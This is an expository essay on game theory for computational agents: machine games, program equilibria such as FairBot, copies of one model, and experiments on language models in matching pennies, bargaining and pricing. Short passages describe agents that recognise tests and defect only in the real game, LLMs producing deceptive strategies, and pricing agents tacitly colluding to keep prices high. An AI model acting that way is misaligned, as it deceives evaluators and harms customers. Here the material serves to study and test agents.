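Suppose an agent receives a large odd number and can declare it prime, declare it composite, or pass. A right answer earns 2, a wrong one loses 1,000, and passing earns 1. In ordinary game theory, the only equilibrium of this one-player game is to give the right answer, however long the number is. In *Game Theory with Costly Computation*, Halpern and Pass (2008) point out that most people would pass once the number is long enough, because the extra 1 wouldn't be worth the effort of finding the answer.

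They model this as a machine game, in which each player chooses a program instead of a strategy. The program receives the player's private information, here the number, and outputs an action. A complexity function assigns each program a complexity on each input, which can represent running time, memory or code length. A player's payoff depends on everyone's actions and complexities. A trading firm, for example, may care only about being faster than its rivals. Ariel Rubinstein studied a simpler version in 1986, in which players choose finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states, and each state reduces the player's payoff.

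Machine games behave differently from ordinary ones. Some have no equilibrium because randomising lowers a player's payoff, as in the earlier version of rock-paper-scissors. In the primality game, the program that is best overall may not be best for the number it receives. If testing a number lowers the payoff by 2, the best program overall always passes. For any prime, a program that declares "prime" without testing would get a higher payoff, but the designer can't know the number is prime without testing it.

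A randomised program can also be strictly better than every deterministic one, which never happens in an ordinary equilibrium. The fastest practical tests for large primes use random numbers and have a tiny chance of error. Ignoring any penalty for computation, answering is better than passing if the chance of error is below 1 in 1,002, so a quick randomised test may be worth running when a deterministic one would be too slow.

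The model doesn't penalize players for the computation needed to choose a program. It assumes that they already know the penalty for running every program on every input, which is reasonable after long experience but not for someone building a new agent. Halpern and Pass also acknowledge that any set of computable strategies becomes an equilibrium if the penalties for the alternatives are large enough. A designer should therefore measure these penalties before using them to predict what other agents will do.

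### Counting the rounds

A penalty for computation might explain why players cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs below come from *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022).

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In effect, each player chooses between giving the other player 3 and keeping 1. Cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the probability that the other player cooperates by more than 1/3.

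Suppose two programs play 100 rounds and both know the number. Nothing they do in round 100 can affect later play, so both defect. Their moves in round 99 then can't affect round 100, so they defect in round 99 too, and so on back to the first round. This reasoning is called backward induction. Every Nash equilibrium of the repeated game leads to constant defection, which gives each player 100 in total, while constant cooperation would give each 300. People in experiments often cooperate throughout, and Halpern finds it hard to call them irrational when they earn so much more than the supposedly rational players.

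Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. This simple strategy did very well in the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Against it, each defection gains 1 immediately and loses 3 in the next round, if there is one. Suppose the players discount payoffs in round m by a factor of δᵐ, where δ is between 1/3 and 1. Defecting before the last round then loses more than it gains, so the best response in a game of N rounds is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which gains δᴺ.

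To defect only in the last round, a program has to keep track of the round number, which tit-for-tat doesn't need. If the extra memory lowers the program's utility by more than δᴺ, the defection isn't worth it, and two tit-for-tat programs are in equilibrium. With δ = 0.9 and a counter that lowers utility by 0.01, this happens in any game of at least 44 rounds. Earlier explanations of this kind limited the size of the players' automata, but Halpern objects that the resulting strategies are too complex to explain what people do. His account works even if memory lowers only one player's utility. In a long game, that player uses tit-for-tat, and the other does the same until the last round, then defects.

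This explanation assumes that a program loses nothing by remembering the other player's last move. A program that always cooperates also earns 3 per round against tit-for-tat, without remembering anything. If storing the last move lowers a program's payoff even slightly, always cooperating is the better response, so two tit-for-tat programs are no longer in equilibrium. Two programs that always cooperate aren't in equilibrium either, because a program that always defects also needs no memory and would earn 4 per round against either of them.

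The underlying problem is that players in this equilibrium incur a penalty for being able to punish but never use that ability. They could avoid this by using it at the start. One program that does so defects in the first round. After a round in which it defected, it does the opposite of what the other player just did. After a round in which it cooperated, it copies the other player. Two such programs defect once and then cooperate. Against this program, always cooperating earns 0, and always defecting earns 1 and 4 in alternate rounds, an average of 2.5. Two of these programs are in equilibrium if δ is above 1/2, the penalty for remembering one move is small, and the penalty for counting rounds is still too large to make counting worthwhile.

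A program needs almost no memory to count rounds, and many environments tell an agent the round number anyway, so a designer shouldn't expect memory limits to keep an opponent cooperative. Someone who controls the rules can encourage cooperation more reliably by making the end of the game unpredictable. If there is always another round with probability c, defecting against tit-for-tat gains 1 now and loses 3c on average in the next round, so cooperating is better when c is above 1/3. Constant defection is still an equilibrium, however. Tit-for-tat also handles errors badly. After one accidental defection, two tit-for-tat programs take turns defecting and average 2 per round instead of 3.

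### Choosing to use less computing power

Limited computing power can prevent an equilibrium even if there is no penalty for using it. In *Will AI Trade?*, Li and Deng (2025) study two agents that play matching pennies forever. The winner of each round gets 1 and the loser gets 0. Each agent commits in advance to a sequence of moves that eventually repeats, and the length of the repeating part represents the agent's computing power.

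Li and Deng first require both agents to use all their power. Suppose one repeats heads–tails and the other repeats heads–tails–tails. Since 2 and 3 have no common factor, each move in one cycle meets each move in the other exactly once every six rounds, as if the agents were mixing independently. In every finite two-player game, agents with long cycles of slightly different lengths can come as close as they like to an equilibrium. If the lengths are equal, the agents stay in step. In matching pennies, one of them then wins at most half the rounds, though it could win every round with a different sequence of the same length.

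When agents can use less than their full power, at least one of them can always gain 1/3 or more per round in matching pennies by switching strategy. The agent with the longer cycle could shorten it to the length of its opponent's and win every round. If that agent wins less than 2/3 of the rounds now, this change would gain it more than 1/3. If it already wins 2/3 or more, its opponent wins at most 1/3 and could raise that to at least 2/3 by reversing all its own moves, a gain of at least 1/3.

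Li and Deng interpret the lack of an equilibrium as "trade", because the agents would keep adjusting their strategies. The analogy is loose, since the agents don't exchange anything. The equilibrium is missing only because the model rules out randomness, and agents that can randomise evenly still have the usual one. For a designer, the model mainly shows that a longer deterministic cycle can't replace randomness.

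### Programs that read each other

Programs that can read each other's code can cooperate in equilibrium even in a single round. In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing an action. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs.

His example is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1. Submitting this program is therefore a best response to the other player's program, even though cooperating is still not a best response to the other player's action. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had described the same program in the 1980s.

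The equilibrium is fragile. In an interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld points out that an extra space in one program would make both defect. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that an irrelevant comment would do the same. The designers therefore have to agree on the exact text in advance, and a routine update to one program would end the cooperation. A list of approved programs would help only with versions the designers already know about.

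Looser checks of the text are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which programs looked for particular words in their opponents' code. He thinks the winner contained those words but defected anyway. A more robust program would respond to what its opponent does, regardless of how the code is written.

### Cooperation by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. As long as its axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

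Two FairBots cooperate with each other. This isn't obvious, because each one's action depends on what it can prove about the other, but Vladimir Slepnev showed it using Löb's theorem, a result in logic.

1. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot.
2. If P has a proof, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. This follows from FairBot's code, so the axioms can prove the statement "if P is provable, then P is true".
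3. Löb's theorem says that whenever the axioms can prove a statement of this form, they can also prove P itself.
4. A proof of P therefore exists, so both FairBots find it and cooperate.

A real program has to limit the length of the proofs it checks, but the result still holds if the limit is high enough. FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate with each other.

A program that seems more trusting than FairBot can do worse. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Two CupodBots both defect, by the same reasoning that makes two FairBots cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled the open problem of what happens when CupodBot meets a FairBot with the same limit on proof length. FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, so CupodBot gets 0.

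Their proof relies on a symmetry. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other, and every proof into another of the same length. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions. Since FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, FairBot must be the one that defects. Duclaux and colleagues checked this proof by computer.

FairBot also has a weakness. It cooperates with programs that always cooperate, even though defecting against them would earn 4 instead of 3. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring, before it cooperates, a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. A bigger obstacle to using either program is that it may be impossible to prove much about the output of a large neural network, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based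 Program Equilibria*.

### Cooperation by simulation

A program can also find out what its opponent will do by running it. But if both programs simply simulate each other, the simulations never end. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this with a program that sometimes cooperates without running a simulation:

1. With a small probability ε, cooperate and stop.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program, giving it this program's code as its input.
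3. Take whatever action the opponent took in that run.

When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain stops with probability ε at every level. If ε is 0.05, each chain contains 20 runs on average. The last program in the chain cooperates and all the others copy it, so both players always cooperate.

If an opponent cooperates with probability p, this program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. An opponent that switches from always defecting to always cooperating loses 1 and gains 3(1 − ε), so cooperating is better if 1 − ε is above 1/3. With ε = 0.05, a constant defector gets 1.15 on average and a constant cooperator gets 3. The condition is the same for tit-for-tat in a game with an uncertain end, with the probability of another round in place of 1 − ε. Oesterheld also compares the two strategies, since both start by cooperating and then copy their opponent.

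He later proved that this program and FairBot cooperate. It also cooperates with PrudentBot if PrudentBot accepts an opponent that cooperates with a constant defector a fraction ε of the time. So programs built with different methods can cooperate even if their designers haven't agreed on the code. The program that requires an exact match cooperates with none of these three programs.

Simulation is harder with more than two players. With three, each program has to simulate two others, so each run starts 2(1 − ε) new runs on average. That is 1.9 when ε is 0.05, so the number of runs can grow without end. Cooper and colleagues avoid this by giving all the programs a shared sequence of random numbers that limits how deep the simulations go. Their programs can then support any payoffs that the players can reach together, as long as each player gets more than the others could hold it to by punishing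 it. Without shared randomness, simulation can't support all the equilibria that exact matching can.

### Many equilibria again

Readable code makes cooperation possible but also makes it harder to choose among equilibria. Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can produce the expected payoffs of any set of mixed strategies, as long as each player gets at least the payoff the others could hold it to. The programs contain a punishment for each player and use it if that player's program differs from the agreed one.

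In the prisoner's dilemma above, each player can hold the other to a payoff of 1. So there is a program equilibrium in which player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates a third of the time. Player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets about 3.67. Another equilibrium reverses the roles. If each player submits the program for the equilibrium it prefers, the programs don't match and both players get 1.

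Duclaux and colleagues calculated the equilibria among eight programs, including FairBot and CupodBot. With the payoffs used here, each player gets 3 in one group of equilibria, 2.5 in another and 1 in a third. They then simulated populations in which programs that earn more become more common. Every population they tried reached full cooperation. A few outcomes among the eight programs depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs, and under the opposite assumption, 95.9 per cent of populations reached full cooperation. In a larger set of ten programs, 97.5 per cent did. These results are encouraging, but they depend on which programs are available at the start.

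### Code that is only partly visible

Real agents rarely reveal everything about themselves, and partial information may make no difference to the pure equilibria. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can make its program take any action without changing what the opponent observes, the pure program equilibria have exactly the same outcomes as the pure equilibria of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

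Testing an agent without seeing its code may not reveal whether it will cooperate, because a program that recognises the tests can cooperate in all of them and defect in the real game. A designer should therefore ask whether the available inspection would expose a version that defects, and needs evidence that the inspected code is the code that will run. These are practical concerns, since Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) found in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* that language models writing programs for such games produced deceptive strategies as well as cooperative ones.

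### Copies of one program

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its strategy alone, but players that are copies of the same program may be unable to change alone. If two copies of a deterministic program receive the same input, they always take the same action. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, they either both cooperate or both defect. People seldom face an opponent this similar, but a language model can easily face a copy of itself.

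Whether one player can really change alone depends on who is making the choice:

- A developer who runs both copies changes both by editing the program. The developer is choosing between 3 for each copy and 1 for each, so the program should cooperate.
- Two companies that use the same model can each change their own instructions to it or switch to another model. Each company can change its strategy alone, so the usual analysis applies to them.
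- A program may reason about its action during the game, knowing that its opponent is a copy. What it should do is a matter of dispute.

Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that rational players who know each other to be rational should cooperate. Barasz and colleagues quote Howard's explanation, which compares the players to two good students doing the same calculation. Just as the students will get the same answer, each player can expect the other to choose as it does. Mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual defection, so each should cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning "superrationality" and thought that knowing the players have similar minds was enough to justify it.

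The opposing argument is that one copy's action doesn't cause the other's. The other copy will either cooperate or defect, and in both cases defecting earns 1 more. Ken Binmore, who rejects cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as irrational, adds that a good player must be ready for opponents who reason differently. He says players who assume everyone reasons as they do are like a bridge expert who usually loses and blames the others for not playing correctly.

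The disagreement is about which probabilities to use. Let a be the probability that the other copy cooperates if this one does, and b the probability that it cooperates if this one defects. Cooperating earns 3a on average and defecting earns 1 + 3b, so cooperating is better if a − b is above 1/3. Supporters of cooperation treat each action as evidence of what the other copy does, so for exact copies a is 1 and b is 0. Their opponents count only what an action causes, and one copy's action has no effect on the other's, so a and b are equal and defecting is always better. Philosophers have the same disagreement about Newcomb's problem, in which a player's reward depends on a very reliable earlier prediction of the player's choice.

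Those who favor cooperating can reasonably object that the argument for defecting relies on comparisons with outcomes where one copy cooperates and the other defects, which is impossible if the copies and their inputs are identical. Those who favor defecting can reasonably reply that anyone weighing options has to consider actions they won't take, and that having evidence about what the other copy will do is different from influencing it.

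The similarity between real agents is usually imperfect. Two copies of a language model may receive different prompts, and random sampling can give them different answers to the same prompt. A designer can estimate a − b by comparing how often one copy cooperates when the other does with how often it cooperates when the other defects. Measuring how often they agree isn't enough, because two agents that each defect 95 per cent of the time will agree about 90 per cent of the time even if their choices are independent and a − b is therefore zero.

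The developer of both copies can avoid the philosophical dispute by deciding before the game whether they will cooperate. The choice of program causes both copies' actions, so both sides of the dispute should recommend a program that cooperates with its copies. If the developer leaves the decision to the program's reasoning during the game, the copies may follow the argument for defecting and get 1 each. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) also considers the problem from the agent designers' position.

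The program still has to recognise its copies. A rival could deploy a modified version that uses the same name and writing style but defects, and that version would get 4 while the original got 0. The developer therefore needs a check that the modified version would fail, such as a cryptographic signature from a system that confirms which code is running.

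## Testing how artificial agents actually play

An agent may not play the strategy its designer intended. With language models and most agents that learned by trial and error, the designer can't read the strategy from the code and has to estimate it by running the agent many times.

### A test procedure

1. Fix the payoffs. Write down the whole game, including the number of rounds, and calculate its equilibria and safety levels before the first run. Then ask the agent what it would earn in each outcome. If it answers wrongly, its later choices reveal little about its strategy.
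2. Estimate how often the agent takes each action, and calculate how much more it could have earned against the opponents it actually met. A large gap indicates a mistake or an aim that the payoffs leave out. Then calculate what it would earn against an opponent that knew its habits and best-responded to them. If that is much less, its results will probably get worse as opponents learn.
3. Keep the game the same and change the names of the actions, their order and the story around them. If the agent's choices change, the earlier runs partly measured its response to the wording.
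4. Change the opponents. Use copies of the agent, other models, simple fixed programs and an opponent trained to exploit it. If the results vary a lot, a score against one opponent doesn't predict the score against another.
5. Compare the agent's play with equilibrium, with maximin and with people in the same game. Outside two-player zero-sum games, being close to equilibrium doesn't make an agent safe. Being close to maximin suggests caution. Resembling people is useful in an agent that has to predict them, but it may also mean that the agent shares their mistakes.

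### Choosing a mixed strategy

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) ran most of these steps on six models playing a variant of matching pennies. Three were commercial (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash) and three had downloadable weights (Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5). The prompt described a single simultaneous choice against "another participant", listed both players' earnings and didn't mention equilibrium. Foster varied how much the row player won in one outcome. In the most lopsided version, the payoffs were these multiples of a base prize.

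| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 8, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

In equilibrium, the row player chooses Top half the time, because that keeps the column player indifferent. This stays true however large the 8 becomes. The column player chooses Left an eighth of the time, and the row player earns 1.875 on average. The row player's maximin strategy, choosing Top an eighth of the time, guarantees the same average. Maximin also guarantees the equilibrium payoff in Aumann's game, discussed in an earlier section.

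When the models reasoned before answering, they chose Top between 95 and 99.7 per cent of the time. People chose it 96 per cent of the time in a 2001 experiment by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt. The models' play was therefore close to that of people and far from both theoretical benchmarks.

Whether this is a mistake depends on the opponent. If a model chooses Top 95 per cent of the time and its opponent always chooses Right, the model earns 1.05, far below the 1.875 it could have guaranteed. But GPT-6 Luna, as the column player, chose Left 23.1 per cent of the time. Against Luna, Top earns about 2.62 and Bottom about 1.77, so always choosing Top is the best response. A designer who tested the model only against Luna would find almost nothing to correct.

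Foster also points out that many users may delegate decisions to the same model. An opponent that has learned the model's habits from one copy could exploit them against all the others.

### Averages that look like mixing

With the 8 replaced by 2, the game becomes ordinary matching pennies with different numbers. The models chose Top about half the time, as they would in equilibrium, but an opponent that knew which action was listed first could have predicted nearly every choice the three commercial models made as row players. Foster used 12 versions of each prompt, with different letters for the actions and Top listed first in half of them. These three models chose whichever action came first in 348 to 355 of 360 replies.

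Labels affected the models' choices most when the models had to answer immediately. Nemotron chose an action 48 percentage points more often when it was labeled Z than when it was labeled W.

These results also affect how many runs a test needs. For a choice made about half the time, 120 independent replies give a 95 per cent margin of error of about nine percentage points, and 480 give about 4.5. But repeating one prompt may reveal very little about how the model would respond to other wordings. For 65 of the 72 row-player prompts in the versions with larger prizes, Gemma 4 chose Top in all 40 replies. A designer with a fixed number of runs should therefore use more of them on new wordings and fewer on repetitions.

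### Carrying out a mixed strategy

A model may fail to mix correctly because it picks the wrong probabilities or because it can't act on the right ones. To test the second possibility, Foster removed the opponent and told each model to choose one letter with a given probability, from 1 to 99 per cent. Without a tool for generating random numbers, no model did this reliably. Showing the models their own previous choices didn't solve the problem.

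A random number tool made the models much more accurate at this task. But most of them remained exploitable in the game itself because they still had to choose the probabilities. The designer can avoid both problems by calculating the mixture in advance and having ordinary code, rather than the language model, draw each action from it.

A good record against an equilibrium strategy doesn't show that a model can play a mixed strategy. *GENSTRAT* (2026) had ten models play 27 games with known equilibria against the equilibrium strategy, and the frontier models broke even. In tests from September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose a best response to that strategy 99 per cent of the time. On the hardest games, most other frontier models did so between 87 and 95 per cent of the time. These results are impressive because finding a best response in an unfamiliar game takes skill. But always showing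 heads in matching pennies would score 100 per cent on this measure, so the designer also has to measure exploitability.

### Stories, numbers and the order of options

Deployed agents usually face a situation described in words, with no payoff table. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) built 1,535 such situations from a catalogue of AI risks for *GT-HarmBench*. In one, a prisoner's dilemma, two defence ministers each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. GPT-5.1 wrote the situations and filtered them for quality. Two people then sorted a sample of 30 into types of game and agreed on 26.

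Cobben and colleagues tested 15 models, most of them from late 2025. They had each model play both sides of every scenario and recorded how often the two choices produced the highest total payoff. The average was 61 per cent. The table gives percentages for four of the models.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt | All scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 98 | 92 | 70 | 87 |
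| **GPT-5.2** | 59 | 91 | 31 | 63 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 18 | 91 | 85 | 63 |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast** | 2 | 54 | 20 | 35 |
| **Average of all 15** | 47 | 77 | 57 | 61 |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash have the same overall score but behave very differently. Gemini 3 Flash usually defects in the prisoner's dilemma and cooperates in the stag hunt, as a self-interested player would if it trusted its partner to do the same. GPT-5.2 cooperates more often in the prisoner's dilemma than in the stag hunt, which self-interest can't explain. An overall score is therefore a poor basis for choosing a model. It also combines two kinds of failure. Players who defect in a prisoner's dilemma are playing the equilibrium, but two players who both hunt hare have missed an equilibrium that is better for both.

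The form of the prompt strongly affected how the models played. When Cobben and colleagues added the numerical payoffs to the stories, equilibrium outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken became 7.7 percentage points more common, and outcomes with the highest total payoff became 10.6 points less common. Some models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, hardly changed, while others cooperated much less. When the prompt contained only the payoffs, the models reached the equilibrium in 91 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas. A laboratory test that presents only a payoff table could therefore badly underestimate how often an agent will cooperate in deployment.

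In simple coordination games, where both players only need to pick the same option, the models succeeded 85 per cent of the time when they saw the numbers and the options in a fixed order. Shuffling the options reduced their success rate by 10.5 points on average. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost only 3 to 6 points.

Cobben and colleagues also added text describing remedies such as messages, contracts or a mediator. The description of a mediator raised the share of outcomes with the highest total payoff by 31 percentage points. But in Chicken, crashes rose from 6 per cent of games to 38 per cent with contracts and 26 per cent with messages. After reading that the other side would swerve, models often drove straight, which is the best response if the statement is true. A designer who adds a remedy should therefore test it in each type of game the agent will face.

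### Repeated games with fixed opponents

An agent's choices are easier to interpret when its opponent follows a simple, known rule, because the designer can calculate the best response exactly. Akata, Schulz and colleagues used several such opponents in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025). They also had five language models play each other in 144 types of two-by-two game, each lasting ten rounds, and then studied two games in detail. The models, which included GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, are now obsolete, but the design is still useful.

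In the prisoner's dilemma that Akata and colleagues used, each player got 8 for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 10 and the cooperator got 0. When a programmed opponent defected in the first round and then always cooperated, GPT-4 never cooperated again. Akata and colleagues call this unforgiving, but it is also a best response, since defecting against an opponent that always cooperates earns 10 per round instead of 8.

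Further tests suggest that GPT-4 had not worked out the equilibrium of the ten-round game. Its behaviour didn't change in the last round, or when the experimenters varied the chance that the game would continue. People often cooperate more when future rounds are likely.

The other game was a Battle of the Sexes. If both players chose one option, GPT-4 received 10 and its partner 7. If both chose the other, the amounts were reversed, and a mismatch gave both players nothing. A programmed partner alternated between the options. GPT-4 kept choosing the option that could give it 10, and so earned an average of 5 per round. It could have earned 8.5 by alternating too. New labels, shuffled options, different cover stories and other payoff units made no difference.

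Akata and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's next move. Its predictions were correct from round 5, but it didn't use them when choosing its own moves. When the prompt required a prediction before each choice, GPT-4 began to alternate. In an experiment with 195 people, it also coordinated with its human partners more often with this prompt than with the original one.

More recent agents can show the same gap between knowing and acting. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave negotiating agents information about what the other side wanted. The agents represented those preferences accurately early in their reasoning, but this didn't reliably get them better deals. A test should therefore score an agent's predictions separately from its choices.

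Comparing artificial agents with people is fair only if both face the same opponents. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), people and language models played rock-paper-scissors against the same programs, and the experimenters renamed the options for the models because some models favour particular words or numbers. But each person played against all three levels of opponent while each model played against only one, so the two groups had different amounts of practice.

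### Bargaining between models

Bargaining shows more clearly how much a result can depend on the opponent. In December 2026, Yale publicised an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five AI models (Newsroom America, *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations*, 2026). The announcement didn't name the models, but its figures match those of a tournament that Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues published in April in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026). The tournament used models that were already old by December: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek-V3.

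Each seller had a private minimum price and each buyer a private maximum. Each earned the difference between its limit and the price if they traded, and 0 otherwise. The seller posted a price first, and the two then exchanged offers and messages for up to ten rounds. Formal offers were separate from messages, so it was clear what each agent had agreed to. Every model played both roles against every model, including itself, over the same 600 products. For 400 of the products, there was a price that would benefit both sides, and the other 200 had none.

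When a profitable trade existed, o3 did best in both roles, capturing 47.2 per cent of the available gain as a buyer and 77.0 per cent as a seller. As a seller, it opened at about three times its minimum price, compared with about twice for the other models, and then made large concessions. It still completed 95.6 per cent of its sales. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and captured only 24.3 per cent of the gain. It also closed the fewest deals, so conceding quickly didn't make agreement more likely.

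An agent in this game can always guarantee itself 0 by walking away, so accepting a price beyond its limit puts it below its safety level. The prompt explicitly prohibited such deals. When no profitable trade existed, GPT-4.1 as a seller accepted a loss in 2.3 per cent of negotiations on average, but in 11.5 per cent of those against o3. Since each seller met five buyers equally often, o3 must have accounted for essentially all of these losses. A designer who left o3 out of the tests would have thought that GPT-4.1 always respected its limit.

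Newer models' results also depend on the opponent. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) paired GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max with one another in 1,440 negotiations. GPT-5.2 captured 37.9 per cent of the gain as a buyer against itself, but this figure reflects the habits of both copies, so it isn't a fixed measure of the model's skill. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had 18 models bargain with simulated suppliers that followed six patterns of behaviour. The average result varied about four times as much between models as between patterns. Even so, a model's rank could change by up to thirteen places depending on the pattern, so a ranking against one type of supplier may not hold for another.

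Designers can also find opponents they wouldn't have thought of themselves. MIT Sloan describes a competition in which people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for agents that then negotiated with each other over 180,000 times. To compare agents with humans, *PieArena* (2026) collected 167 negotiation sessions at a business school and reports that frontier agents perform at the level of MBA students.

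### Why programs may keep prices high

Suppose several sellers offer the same product, which costs them nothing to supply, and the customer buys from whichever charges least. Prices range from 0 to 1, and sellers that tie share the sale. If two sellers both charge 0.80, each earns 0.40, but either could earn 0.79 by charging a little less. The same reasoning applies at almost any price, so in a single round the equilibrium price is close to zero.

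If the game repeats, high prices can be an equilibrium. Suppose both sellers charge 1 until somebody undercuts, and charge 0 from then on. Each earns 0.5 per round while the price stays at 1. A seller that undercuts earns almost 1 once and nothing afterwards. If each round is followed by another with probability c, continuing to charge 1 earns an expected total of 0.5/(1 − c), which is more than undercutting earns when c is above 1/2. With ten sellers, each earns only 0.1 per round, so c has to be above 0.9. The threat to charge 0 is credible because, once everyone else charges 0, no seller can gain by charging a different price.

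High prices therefore don't show that pricing programs have made a mistake or exchanged secret messages. To find out what keeps prices up, a tester can force one program to cut its price and watch the others. If they cut their prices too and later raise them again, the threat of such retaliation is probably keeping prices high. If they don't react, they may not have learned that undercutting is profitable, and a better program could take their customers.

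In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues tested how simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When the experimenters forced one to cut its price, the others punished it with lower prices for a while, then gradually returned to high prices.

Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer later ran pricing experiments with agents based on language models, including GPT-4. These agents also quickly reached high prices, although their instructions didn't tell them to collude. Their written reasoning suggested that they kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. Seemingly harmless changes to the instructions substantially affected prices, so someone testing a pricing agent should vary its instructions as well as its rivals.

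Evidence also comes from real markets. Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations used it, so they inferred this from sudden changes in how stations set prices. Profit margins rose at stations with competitors nearby. In markets with two stations, they rose only if both had adopted the software. This fits the idea that the programs weaken competition, but the data don't show whether they used threats.

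### When one seller sets prices by hand

In *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025) analyze theoretically what happens if a person replaces one of the programs. They assume that the programs were in an equilibrium of the repeated game and that the person's average regret shrinks to zero. They prove that if the person replaces a seller that earned no more than the median profit, the average market price with N sellers falls to at most about (1 + ln N)/N.

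1. The highest possible price is 1, so each program earned at most 1/N per round.
2. Replacing one program with the person can't raise that seller's earnings noticeably above 1/N, because otherwise the programs wouldn't have been in equilibrium.
3. The person has almost no regret, so no fixed price p would have earned much more than 1/N either. A fixed price p wins the sale whenever all the other sellers charge more than p. This can therefore happen in at most about 1/(Np) of the rounds.
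4. Under that limit, the average of the others' lowest price is at most about (1 + ln N)/N, and the market price can't be higher than their lowest price.

The limit is 0.85 with two sellers, which offers customers little protection, but it falls to 0.33 with ten and 0.06 with a hundred. It also falls quickly if several people replace programs, to about 0.09 with five people. But these results assume that the programs don't adapt to the replacement. Collina and colleagues show that programs that know who has been replaced can keep prices high in a market of any size. Tests in which every seller runs the same software could therefore overestimate or underestimate prices in a mixed market, so a tester should include some sellers that follow simple rules.

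### What the agent is trying to achieve

The designer of a test sets its payoffs, but the agent may be pursuing something else. An agent that departs from equilibrium may therefore have other aims, have made an error, or have understood the situation differently. Researchers can almost never tell which explanation is right from a single choice in one game.

Suppose an agent cares about its own payoff plus w times the other player's. In the prisoner's dilemma that Akata and colleagues used, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 8 + 8w and defecting against one is worth 10, so the agent prefers to cooperate if w is above 1/4. Against a defector, it prefers to cooperate only if w is above 1. An agent with w = 1/2 is therefore playing a stag hunt. It will cooperate if it thinks the other player is more than 5/9 likely to cooperate, and defect otherwise. If it defects, the designer can't tell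 whether it is selfish or just expected the other player to defect.

Experimenters can avoid this problem by controlling what the agent believes. Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that its opponent would defect once and then always cooperate. GPT-4 still defected in every round, which implies that w was below 1/4 if it believed them.

The same approach can reveal errors. In the Battle of the Sexes, GPT-4 reduced its own average payoff from 8.5 to 5 and its partner's from 8.5 to 3.5 by not alternating. No positive value of w can explain a choice that makes both players worse off. GPT-4 could predict its partner's moves, so it most likely failed to use its predictions.

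Testing an agent in both roles can also help rule out explanations for its choices. In Foster's game, maximising the total payoff could explain the models' preference for Top, since Top and Left together give 9 and every other outcome gives 3. A column player maximising the total would choose Left more often as the row player's prize grew. But five of the six models chose Left less often when the prize doubled from 2 to 4, so maximising the total can't be the main reason for their choices.

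A model may also infer things from a story that the payoff table leaves out. *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* describes GPT-4 in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between friends. In game theory, the lack of future rounds removes a reason to cooperate, but GPT-4's output gave it as a reason to cooperate, because the friends would have no later chance to repair the damage. If friendship matters to the person the agent represents, this isn't an error, and the designer's payoffs were wrong to leave it out.

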